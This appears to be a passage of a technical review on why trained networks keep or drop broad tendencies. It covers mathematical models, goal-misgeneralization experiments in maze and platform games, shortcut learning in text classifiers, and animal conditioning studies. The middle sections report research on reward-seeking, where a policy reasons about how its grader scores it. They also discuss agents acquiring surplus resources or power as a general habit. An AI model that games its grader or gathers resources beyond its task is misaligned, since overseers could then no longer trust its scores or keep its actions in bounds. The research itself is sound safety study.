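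$$\frac{dz_B}{dt} = (1-q)\,\pi_A(1-\pi_A) - 2q\,\pi_B(1-\pi_B).$$

If the tendency is equally probable in both contexts, this is positive whenever $q$ is below one third. The tendency then gets stronger in the context that penalizes it, much as the linear network's prediction that salmon can fly strengthened before it weakened. At $q = 1\%$ and a starting probability of 99%, the probability in B rises to 99.93% before it falls. It eventually falls because training in A has less effect as the tendency's probability there approaches 100%.

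| Share of training in the failing context | Time until the tendency falls from 99% to 50% there | Its probability at that time in a context outside training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,000 | 97% |
| 1% | about 170,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | about 17 million | 99.7% |

For small $q$, the time is roughly $o/(6q^2)$. Making the failing context ten times rarer therefore makes narrowing nearly a hundred times slower, compared with ten times slower in the squared-error model. The last column shows that when the policy has half unlearned the tendency in B, it still acts on the tendency almost every time in a context it has never met. Contexts that resemble B more than A would presumably inherit some of the correction, but this model does not represent similarity between contexts.

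Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which gives some protection against this runaway certainty. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses the known result that the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. With two options, the final log-odds in each training context are the reference log-odds plus $\Delta(x)/\beta$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the difference in reward between the options.

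The reference penalty can narrow a tendency even where the tendency loses no reward. Where the tendency earns the same reward as the alternative, $\Delta(x) = 0$, and the best policy acts on it as often as the reference policy does. If the tendency had spread there from other contexts, it recedes. The same penalty protects tendencies that the reference policy already had. Suppose the reference policy acts on a tendency 99% of the time, and doing so earns one unit less reward than the alternative. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy still acts on it 93% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it does so less than 1% of the time. Neither the reward nor the reference penalty acts directly on contexts that are missing from training.

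### When near-optimal training permits a proxy goal

Training ends before it reaches the exact optimum, so it may never correct a small enough loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in their first theorem that a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still count as near-optimal if the share $\alpha$ of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the tolerated shortfall $\varepsilon$.

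If the tolerance is 2% and distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, even a policy that fails completely in those levels qualifies. If the tolerance is 1% and they make up 2%, a policy that fails completely in them loses 2% overall and doesn't qualify, but one that fails in half of them loses 1% and does. In general, the average loss within distinguishing levels can be as high as $\varepsilon/\alpha$, which is one half in the second example and would be one tenth if distinguishing levels made up 10% of training at the same tolerance.

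Suppose 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and a policy that pursues the proxy optimally can fall short of the intended goal by more than half of the reward scale in each. The theorem then implies that some policy is near-optimal in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the intended goal there by more than 45% of the scale.

The theorem doesn't predict which near-optimal policy training will find, but the two-option model suggests one way training could find a bad one. If the policy came to choose the proxy behavior almost every time early in training, rare penalties would take very long to change that, and training would probably stop first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in experiments that standard training often produced proxy-pursuing agents when distinguishing levels were rare.

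### Choosing where to train

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, which does not depend on how common each level is. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. Training minimizes the worst regret that an adversary could produce by choosing the levels, instead of maximizing the average return.

The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of those levels, including the one found in deployment. A distinguishing level that would appear once in a million random draws counts as much as any other, because the adversary can choose it every time.

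Minimizing worst-case regret would work better than maximizing worst-case return. An adversary looking for low returns could pick mazes where the cheese is unreachable behind a wall, in which every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Regret is also zero in such a maze, so an adversary looking for high regret has no reason to choose it.

In the two-option model, the adversary raises $p(x)$ for contexts where the tendency fails. This addresses the rarity of those contexts but does not change the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, so a near-certain tendency would still change slowly.

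The guarantee depends on several assumptions. If the policy can't fully observe the level, the bound must include regret that no policy could avoid. If the adversary finds levels somewhat less bad than the worst, the bound weakens in proportion. Developers must also be able to train in the levels that expose the proxy, with a correct reward, though they don't need to know in advance what the proxy is or which levels those are. The correct reward may be the hardest part to secure, because designers are less likely to have checked a reward function in unusual situations than in common ones. If the reward in a rare level mistakenly favors the proxy, pursuing the proxy produces no regret there, so the adversary won't select that level.

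Training often can't cover every kind of situation. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) study this problem with an economic model that they apply to companies and families as well as AI. A principal chooses which states to train an agent in and what action to prescribe in each. The agent follows its training in those states, and elsewhere it acts on a bias that training has shifted. In this model, the best training over-corrects. For example, an agent that tends to acquire too much would learn to acquire less than the ideal amount in the trained states, because this shifts its bias further in the untrained ones. The principal also chooses training states partly for how well their lessons carry over to other states.

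Both conclusions depend on knowing how the bias can vary. If any pattern of bias across states is possible, training in one state doesn't reliably help in another, and the best plan is to train in the states that matter most individually. This corresponds to removing $\theta$ from the two-option model and keeping only the separate $\phi_x$. Gao and Wolitzky find that under-correction, or even no training, can be best when the objective is sufficiently pessimistic.

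### Selection among traits

For a tendency that an answer either shows or doesn't, $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the variance and $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$ is exactly its covariance with reward. This connects the two-option model to the Price equation introduced earlier. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* uses a similar local approximation, in which the average of a feature $f$ changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Under that approximation, the 25-fold slowdown for a near-certain tendency applies to the probability itself.

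A trait can covary with reward only if answers differ in that trait. In the simulations of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait can't change at all if no answer has it. By the same reasoning, training can't select against a trait that every answer has. Including a context where a broad tendency fails is therefore not enough to narrow the tendency, because the network must also sometimes do something else in that context.

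The paper also reports a test on a small language model, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the share of correct suggestions varied from 10% to 90% between runs. The researchers measured copying by comparing how often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the suggestion named that answer and when it named a different wrong one. In runs where at least half of the suggestions were correct, the model ended up following almost every incorrect suggestion in the test. The covariance estimates closely tracked the rise in copying.

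In the run with 50% correct suggestions, half of the training examples penalized copying, but the tendency still became almost universal. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. The model could tell good suggestions from bad ones only by doing the arithmetic, which it probably couldn't do reliably, and a network can't learn an exception for a context it can't recognize, however common it is.

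The Price equation alone cannot predict how training will change a model. The estimates in this experiment used the model's probabilities before and after each training step, so they explain changes that had already happened. The covariance with reward is more useful for prediction because it needs only current answers and their scores. However, it holds only for limited stretches of training, and it treats a feature's value as fixed, although *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* notes that a reward model may reward formatting less in an answer that already contains a dozen formatted elements.

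*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about such changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and measuring the pressures is partly meant to make them testable. The researchers verified the framework empirically on several training setups and models. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

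### Why varied training may favor general strategies

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a mechanism for that prediction. It considers a policy that sometimes reasons explicitly about how a grader will score its answer and then acts on that reasoning, which the post calls reward-seeking. In each environment, the average reward is

$$R = P\,S + (1-P)\,L.$$

Here the propensity $P$ is the probability that the policy reasons about reward. The reward-seeking skill $S$ is the average reward when it does, and the local skill $L$ is the average reward when it relies on habits specific to the environment. The log-odds of $P$ rise in proportion to $P(1-P)(S-L)$, so the skill gap $S-L$ corresponds to $\Delta$.

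Unlike $\Delta$, the skill gap changes during training, because both skills improve with practice. How fast each improves depends on its learnability and on how often the policy uses it. If $P$ starts at 1%, local habits get 99% of the practice. They may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and then the pressure toward reward-seeking disappears. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and local habits improve slowly, or if it starts without one but improves fast enough to pull ahead soon.

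Training in several environments favors general strategies over local habits when progress on the general strategies transfers between environments. Suppose there are 100 similar environments, and 10% of the progress in reward-seeking made in each one transfers to every other. Reward-seeking skill then improves $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ times as fast as it would with one environment, while local habits that don't transfer improve no faster. If the total amount of training is fixed, each environment gets a hundredth of it, so local habits improve at 1% of their single-environment speed and reward-seeking at 10.9%.

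The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number rises as the starting propensity falls, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Even a very rare pattern of reasoning can therefore come to dominate if training is varied enough. The same kind of relation appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty, where transfer was weaker between environments that differed more. Each version of the simulation was rescaled to match the others at one point, so the slopes are informative but the absolute numbers of environments are not.

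These results are about equations, and the post's author did not train any language models. The post proposes an experiment that would give a language model an advantage when it reasons about reward, raise the starting propensity, and measure whether growth and transfer follow the predicted curves. The author calls several of the mathematical model's assumptions strong and unrealistic. For example, it assumes that transfer from different environments simply adds up and that getting better at local habits does not improve reward-seeking skill. The author expects that reward-seeking would be easier to reach if getting better at local habits did help.

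Readers of the post raised other objections. One wanted the model to account for the effort a strategy takes, since reasoning about a grader in every task takes more effort than following a simple habit. Another pointed out that context-specific drives might bring the most effective strategies to mind more readily, and so be easier to learn. Measurements on real models are mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking grew during one model's training, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

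Reward-seeking is an extreme case for the claim about penalties because training almost never penalizes it. If the policy is capable enough and can infer what the grader wants, seeking reward never scores worse than the alternative, except where training penalizes longer reasoning. *Physics of RL* suggests that the same equations could describe other patterns that increase reward in a large enough part of training, such as seeking power as a means to other ends. A wider range of environments strengthens whatever patterns transfer between them, but it is also more likely to include some where acquiring power reduces reward overall.

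## Experiments with game-playing agents and text classifiers

Theory predicts that a tendency narrows slowly when the contexts where it fails are rare, but the theory's time units don't convert into a number of games or sentences. Experiments on small networks provide such numbers. In most of them, researchers train a network on tasks where a shortcut nearly always works, vary the share of training examples in which it fails, and look for the smallest share at which the trained network doesn't rely on the shortcut. The shares that sufficed range from zero to half.

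### The coin and the corner

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. One uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

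The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, the smallest share they tried, made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it sometimes, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, which suggests they had learned something about the coin as well as about running right.

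These agents also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was high near the end of the level and barely changed when a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. So one training run had produced two proxies, "reach the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the part that chooses actions, because nothing in training had distinguished between them.

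In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained other mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a different size of region for each mouse. Mice trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

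This is compatible with the CoinRun result, even though the corner was nearly always the wrong place, because these levels penalize going to the exact corner but hardly penalize going to that part of the maze first. In a region five cells wide and five high, for example, the cheese lies exactly in the corner in only one level in 25, but a mouse that heads for the corner and looks around when it gets close loses only a few steps. The tendency narrowed about as much as was needed in the levels where it failed.

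### Thresholds in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used much smaller proportions of distinguishing levels, where the proxy can fail. They built three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid and made these levels between 0.001% and 10% of training. They also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the mixture for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

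| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Dose that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these doses the agents were still competent. They scored well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner, collected the dish or carried more keys than they could use, so their low scores in distinguishing levels count as goal misgeneralization rather than a lack of skill.

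The change from one goal to the other was also patchy. For the corner world, the researchers tested individual trained agents with the cheese in each open cell of one maze. As the dose rose, agents found the cheese in more of the cells, but some agents still failed in certain cells. An average score can hide this, because an agent that succeeds in most distinguishing levels may have learned the intended goal in some parts of the maze and kept the proxy in others.

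The dish world's threshold of 1% is so much lower partly because of how the researchers represented the dish in the input. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for the mouse and so on. The main experiments gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones, to make the dish easier to detect. When the dish had only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small doses. Adding copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish, even though the rewards and levels stayed the same.

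Longer training helped a little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish world to 1,500 million steps and tested the agents every 100 million. At a dose of 0.1%, the agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps, then gradually stopped. This is narrowing in the strict sense because the same agents were tested before and after the change. At lower doses, extra training had diminishing returns and never fully compensated for the lower dose.

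A rough calculation suggests that the total number of training steps in distinguishing levels matters more than their share. At 1%, 200 million steps include about 2 million in distinguishing levels, and at 0.1%, 1,500 million steps include about 1.5 million. If so, a share of 0.01% would need some 20 billion steps. The experiment has too few data points to tell this relation from the steeper one in the two-option model, where a context ten times rarer took nearly a hundred times as long.

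### Searching for levels where the agent fails

Developers can train more often on the levels with the highest regret instead of training for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations to the minimax regret objective.

The simpler method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some cycles it generates new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other cycles it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce a distinguishing level only by altering another distinguishing level.

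Both methods generally trained on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have. In the corner world, every version generalized correctly when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including one in 100,000. In some tests, regret-based selection also succeeded when training misplaced the cheese only within a limited area around the corner and evaluation placed it anywhere. These methods took about twice as much computing time as ordinary training for the same number of training steps.

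Training can succeed even when the level generator produces no distinguishing levels. In another experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. These edits turned ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, and ACCEL kept them in its store because they had high regret. Training therefore included failing contexts even though the generator supplied none, so the result fits the strict form of the claim. The result also depends on edits being able to produce some distinguishing levels.

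Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret failed badly. The store filled with unsolvable mazes, which made up around 80% of it in most of the corner-world runs. The agents did poorly even in ordinary levels.

### Surplus keys as a model of resources

Keys and Chests is the most relevant of the three worlds to the question about acquiring resources. An agent that collects surplus keys there loses only the time it takes to fetch them.

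The penalty for a detour is small, because both groups of researchers discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. A detour of 20 steps lowers the value of every later chest by 2%, and one of 100 steps lowers it by about 10%. The loss becomes large only if the agent runs out of time with chests still closed. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, time runs out after 128 steps. By contrast, a mouse that sits in an empty corner until the end of the episode loses the entire reward. In the two-option model, the time needed for narrowing is inversely proportional to the penalty, so a 2% loss takes fifty times as long as a total loss to narrow the tendency by the same amount.

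Yet the threshold was about 10% in both worlds. The comparison isn't clean, because the key-gathering agents trained for twice as many steps and had a stronger incentive to keep trying varied actions. Detours also add up over ten keys. Langosco and colleagues saw more extreme key-seeking in their own game, which displays the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

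Regret-based training failed most clearly in this world because of how regret was estimated. To calculate regret exactly, the researchers used a program that compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. This is possible for a small maze but not for most tasks developers care about. The practical alternative is to subtract the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there.

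This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the agent can get a high return only by skipping most of the keys and finding the chests quickly. An agent that gathers keys rarely does this by chance, so its best return is close to its usual one. The estimated regret is therefore small, and the level drops out of the store. ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training because it steered training away from the levels that would have corrected the agent.

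The agent rarely tries anything else, which is also why a near-certain tendency responds slowly to penalties. A search for failures therefore needs an independent measure of what the agent could have achieved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best possible return, or using a critic's predictions.

Conversely, agents trained only on levels with plentiful keys did poorly when keys were scarce and chests plentiful. Replacing contexts that reward acquisition with contexts that penalize it doesn't teach an agent when to acquire.

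### How the corner habit gives way

Most of these experiments tested agents only after training, so they can't show whether a tendency narrowed or never spread widely. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed agents throughout training in a simplified corner world without inner walls. In their main setting, the cheese was in a random position in 60% of levels and in the top left corner in the rest.

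Training typically went through three stages. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. It then headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. Finally, it went to the cheese wherever it was. Each stage lasted a long time, and the changes between them were quick. The agent therefore developed a habit of heading for the corner and kept it for a while, even though most levels put the cheese elsewhere.

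The stages depend on the training conditions. The researchers chose this setting because it most often produced both transitions. With less discounting of later rewards, some agents went straight from the first stage to the third. When the cheese was placed at random in every level, there was no corner stage. When the cheese was always in the corner, agents never moved beyond seeking the corner.

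Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a theory of an idealized learner, which weighs each solution's regret against its complexity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well. In 25 runs, its average estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The idealized learner switches from a simple solution to a better but more complex one after $n^*$ episodes, where

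$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Here $\delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the better solution and $\delta G$ is the extra regret of the simple one. If the simple solution fails only in a rare context, $\delta G$ is proportional to how common that context is. If we use the measured complexity difference of about 200 and assume that the simple solution loses half the reward in each failing level, the switch comes after about 43,000 episodes with a dose of 10% and about 540,000 with a dose of 1%. The absolute numbers mean little, because nobody has worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to gradient descent. The ratio is more interesting. When the context is ten times rarer, the switch takes about twelve times as long. Real training may be slower, because the idealized learner compares all settings of the weights at once and so can't miss a better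 solution by failing to try it.

The paper also applies this reasoning to resource acquisition. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate policy for each, but a general habit of acquiring resources might be much simpler to represent. The idealized learner could then prefer the general habit even if it brought somewhat less reward. The experiments support the idea that agents learn simple policies first, but they used only one kind of environment, with no resources to acquire, so the application to resources rests on analogy.

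Some failing contexts contribute far out of proportion to their number. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each starting position affected different parts of the network. One small group of positions stood out in the first stage. In these, the cheese is right next to the top left corner, and the mouse starts along the adjoining wall, from which moving up and left takes it to the corner but misses the cheese.

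When the researchers removed these positions from training, only 67% of agents reached the cheese-seeking stage by the end, compared with 91% of agents trained on all positions. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner made no significant difference (89% reached it). Given the grid's dimensions, the removed group contains about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions, or about 0.1% of training. A plausible explanation is that these positions are near misses. A mouse that ends up one cell from the cheese will sometimes step onto it by accident, while a mouse ten cells away almost never will, and these accidents give the training update an alternative to reinforce.

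An agent that now seeks the cheese may still contain its old habit of heading for the corner. Early in the third stage, the network seemed to handle positions differently depending on whether heading for the corner had already worked there. Elliott and colleagues hypothesize that the network kept a simple routine for the positions where it had worked and added a more complex one for the rest. During further training, the difference between the two groups shrank and the estimated complexity fell, although behavior hardly changed.

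Other results make it less likely that the difference is left over from the corner habit. The researchers measured how hard it was to push an agent off course by altering its internal activity. If the difference were left over, agents that had skipped the corner stage should have shown less of it, but they showed more. In about four out of five runs, agents trained only with randomly placed cheese also came to treat one or two directions specially, and the random starting weights mostly determined which ones.

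### Counterexamples for text classifiers

Language researchers had found the same problem before these game experiments. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested networks that judge whether one sentence implies another. In the standard training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually followed from it. Networks such as BERT, a leading language model of the time, learned to rely on this overlap, so they tended to judge that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". The training data contained only a few counterexamples. Adding many more largely corrected the error for sentences of the kinds added.

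Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why networks fall back on such shortcuts even though tests of their internal states show that they represent grammar well. They found that they could predict which feature a network would use after fine-tuning from the evidence against the shortcut in the training data and from each feature's extractability, meaning how easily the network can detect it after its earlier training. If the right feature is as easy to extract as the shortcut, the network may need few or no counterexamples. They note that they had not established that this relation is causal.

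Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10, and the reward favored positive text if the rating was above 6 and negative text otherwise. Some prompts contained the word "review" before the rating. A counterexample was a prompt with the word and a low rating. In training without counterexamples, the word appeared exactly when the rating was high, so the model could earn full reward by following either the word or the rating.

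The harder the right feature was to extract, the larger the share of such counterexamples the model needed in training to get high reward on them. It needed none when the feature was easiest to extract, 1% in a task called film_vs_movie, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task called whitespace_count. All of these cases used the same model and training algorithm. The cases that needed no counterexamples are evidence about limited spread rather than narrowing, because the model apparently never came to depend on the shortcut.

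A model could do well on counterexamples without having learned the right rule. Training never included prompts with the right feature but without the shortcut, such as a high rating without the word "review". Adding counterexamples improved performance on these prompts in the rating task, but not in most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt in its training, which left it with no good response to the fourth.

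High doses also caused new errors in the whitespace task. The model did much worse on prompts with both features, apparently because it had learned to always write negative text. When counterexamples make up half of the prompts, only a quarter of all prompts call for positive text, so always writing negative text is right 75% of the time. A model that can't easily detect the right feature may learn to do this instead. The researchers also excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the reported doses apply only to training that went reasonably well.

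Later tests suggest that changing the training data may not remove a shortcut. *Think Twice* (2023) examined models that answer questions about a text. Even models trained on a second dataset, chosen to differ from the usual one, relied on shortcuts more than people did. Their better scores on that dataset don't prove that they had dropped the shortcuts, since some of the same shortcuts may work there too. Larger models and models with more pretraining generally relied on shortcuts less, with some exceptions. Of two models trained on many tasks, Flan-T5 came close to the human level of reliance on average, while T0 relied on shortcuts more than models trained on a single biased dataset.

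Some shortcuts also remain detectable in a network because the task requires them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the right answer, such as extra exclamation marks, from features that help determine it but aren't sufficient, such as word overlap. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data, varying how well a feature predicted the answer. As an irrelevant feature became less predictive, the networks represented it less clearly, but features that helped determine the answer remained easy to detect. Networks should keep representing such features, since judging whether one sentence follows from another requires comparing their words. Training has to change how the network uses the overlap, and a test that only detects the overlap can't show whether that use has changed.

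### What sets the required dose

No single percentage will apply to other systems. In GPT-2, changing only the features produced the range from 0 to 50%, and in the dish world, adding a few redundant copies of one input grid was enough to change the result. Both results suggest that a network needs more counterexamples when it can detect the shortcut more easily than the right feature. For a large pretrained model, ease of detection depends on what the model has already learned, so developers would have to measure it for each tendency.

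How much reward each failure loses also matters, as does the network's chance of finding a better behavior. A developer who wants to correct a habit with little training might therefore start with near misses, where a slight departure from the habit already earns more reward. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, mice trained with cheese near the corner learned to search near the corner. Near misses may be good for starting a correction, but completing it requires more distant failures.

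Most of the thresholds were measured on an easier problem than the one developers face. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents on levels from the same generator that supplied the distinguishing levels in training, so making 10% of the training levels distinguishing ones teaches an agent to handle a kind of failure it has already seen. Experiments that tested an unfamiliar kind, such as high ratings without the word "review", had mixed results. In all of these tasks, the researchers also knew the proxy in advance, and the reward was usually right even in rare cases.

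The game-playing agents started from random weights and learned a single game. They had no general knowledge from which they might infer that a surplus key is useless, which could have lowered the required dose, and no experience of other tasks in which collecting things had been rewarded, which could have raised it. Keys are also a limited kind of resource, because each opens one chest and is then gone. Money or computing power can help with almost any later task, so a surplus is useful more often, and an agent that gathers them would meet fewer situations in which it should have stopped.

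## Evidence from animal and child learning

Psychologists were studying how animals narrow a learned response decades before anyone trained a network to open chests. Their results bear on the claim about penalties because the best-known model of conditioning, in which an animal learns to expect food or a shock from a signal, uses the same arithmetic as gradient descent. Rescorla and Wagner published the model in 1972. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, gives its rule in a form equivalent to

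$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,x_i\,(r - v), \qquad v = \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the intensity of cue $i$ (zero if the cue is absent), $w_i$ is how strongly the animal associates that cue with reward, $r$ is the reward the animal receives, $v$ is the reward it expects, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The derivative of the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(r-v)^2$ with respect to $w_i$ is $-x_i(r-v)$, so the rule is a small step of gradient descent in a linear model. The engineers Widrow and Hoff had published essentially the same rule in 1960. According to *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020), the two pairs worked almost completely independently.

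Suppose a light with weight 0.6 and a tone with weight 0.3 come on together, both at intensity 1, so the expected reward is 0.9. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. If food worth 1 arrives, the error is 0.1 and each weight rises by 0.01. If no food arrives, the error is −0.9 and each weight falls by 0.09. A missing reward therefore acts as a penalty, which is largest when the animal most strongly expected the reward. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) point out in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* that Rescorla and Wagner reduced this penalty by giving absent outcomes half the learning rate of present ones.

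Rats learn when an expected outcome doesn't occur. *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013) describes a 1968 experiment in which Rescorla gave groups of rats the same number of tones followed by shocks, but added tones without shocks for some groups. The more of these extra tones the rats heard, the less they froze at the sound.

### Pigeons and tones

Around 1960, Jenkins and Harrison tested how broadly pigeons apply a response learned to one sound, in an experiment described in the university text *Attention & Categorization*. One group got food for pecking a key during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during a 950 Hz tone. The other heard only the 1,000 Hz tone. Between rewarded periods, the tone and the lights in its box went off, and they came back on together. Both groups then heard tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz. The first group pecked most near 1,000 Hz and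 less at tones further away, while the second pecked about equally at every pitch.

This looks like strong support for the claim, since only the group with a failing context learned to restrict its pecking. A small calculation with the Rescorla-Wagner rule suggests a complication. Suppose the lit key is a cue of intensity 3, each tone has its own cue of intensity 1, and all weights start at zero. If training includes only the 1,000 Hz tone, the response to that tone ends at 1 and the response to any other tone at 0.90. The lit key, which is still there during the test, carries most of the response. If training also includes unrewarded 950 Hz trials, the response to 950 Hz ends at 0, and the response to a third tone that never appeared in training ends at 0.47. A penalty at one pitch therefore weakens the response at others too. (A smooth slope would require neighboring tones to share cues,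 which this version leaves out.)

If that account is right, removing the light should sharpen the tuning without any penalty. In a later replication, pigeons that worked at a lit key again responded only slightly less to other pitches, but pigeons trained and tested in complete darkness were more sharply tuned to 1,000 Hz. So the flat result came at least partly from a competing cue. A tendency can therefore look broad or narrow depending on what the test changes. Changing the pitch barely affected the pigeons with a lit key, but by the same reasoning many would have stopped pecking if the experimenters had kept the tone and turned off the light.

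### Colors and early experience

In 1956, Guttman and Kalish found sharp tuning in pigeons trained without unrewarded alternatives. They gave the pigeons food for pecking at a patch of one color, with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, and then showed them other colors. The pigeons pecked at the new colors too, but more slowly the further the wavelength was from the trained one, according to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination*.

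Lashley and Wade offered a way to reconcile this with the idea that animals learn distinctions from contrast. They argued that an animal that has never experienced differences along some dimension, such as color, should treat all values on it alike. An ordinary pigeon has spent its life telling colors apart, so on this view it had already met cases where treating colors alike failed before the experiment began. A language model's pretraining might likewise supply contrasts that its fine-tuning lacks.

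Several researchers tested the argument by raising birds under only 589-nanometer light, and their results conflict. *Attention & Categorization* reports that Peterson's ducklings responded almost equally to a wide range of colors, while normally raised ducklings were much more selective. But Riley and Leuin trained birds to peck at a 589-nanometer disk ten days after hatching, and a week later the birds pecked more at 569 nanometers than at 550, though they had never seen either color. *Wavelength generalization and preference in monochromatically reared ducklings* (Tracy, 1970) reports that ducklings raised in white light were more selective on average, but several raised in a single color were just as selective. In a second experiment, most of the difference between the groups came from which shades of green they preferred, which has little to do with their ability to tell colors apart.

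Evidence from sound supported the argument better. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds that heard only one sound, and the birds later responded equally to different sounds.

Experience of contrast can therefore sharpen tuning, but at least some birds were tuned to color without it. This doesn't refute the strict form of the claim, because the tuning probably reflects limited spread rather than narrowing. The birds' eyes respond differently to different wavelengths from the start, so what the birds learned about one color spread only partly to others. The tests also included a penalty, because birds usually get no food during them and can learn that responding to the new colors isn't rewarded.

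Adding an unrewarded color affected responses well beyond that color. Chicks that got food at 590 nanometers but not at 580 later responded most to wavelengths longer than 590, a displacement called peak shift. The shift was just as large in chicks raised in a single color, so they responded most to colors they had never seen. Penalizing a tendency in one context can thus leave it strongest in a context that training never included.

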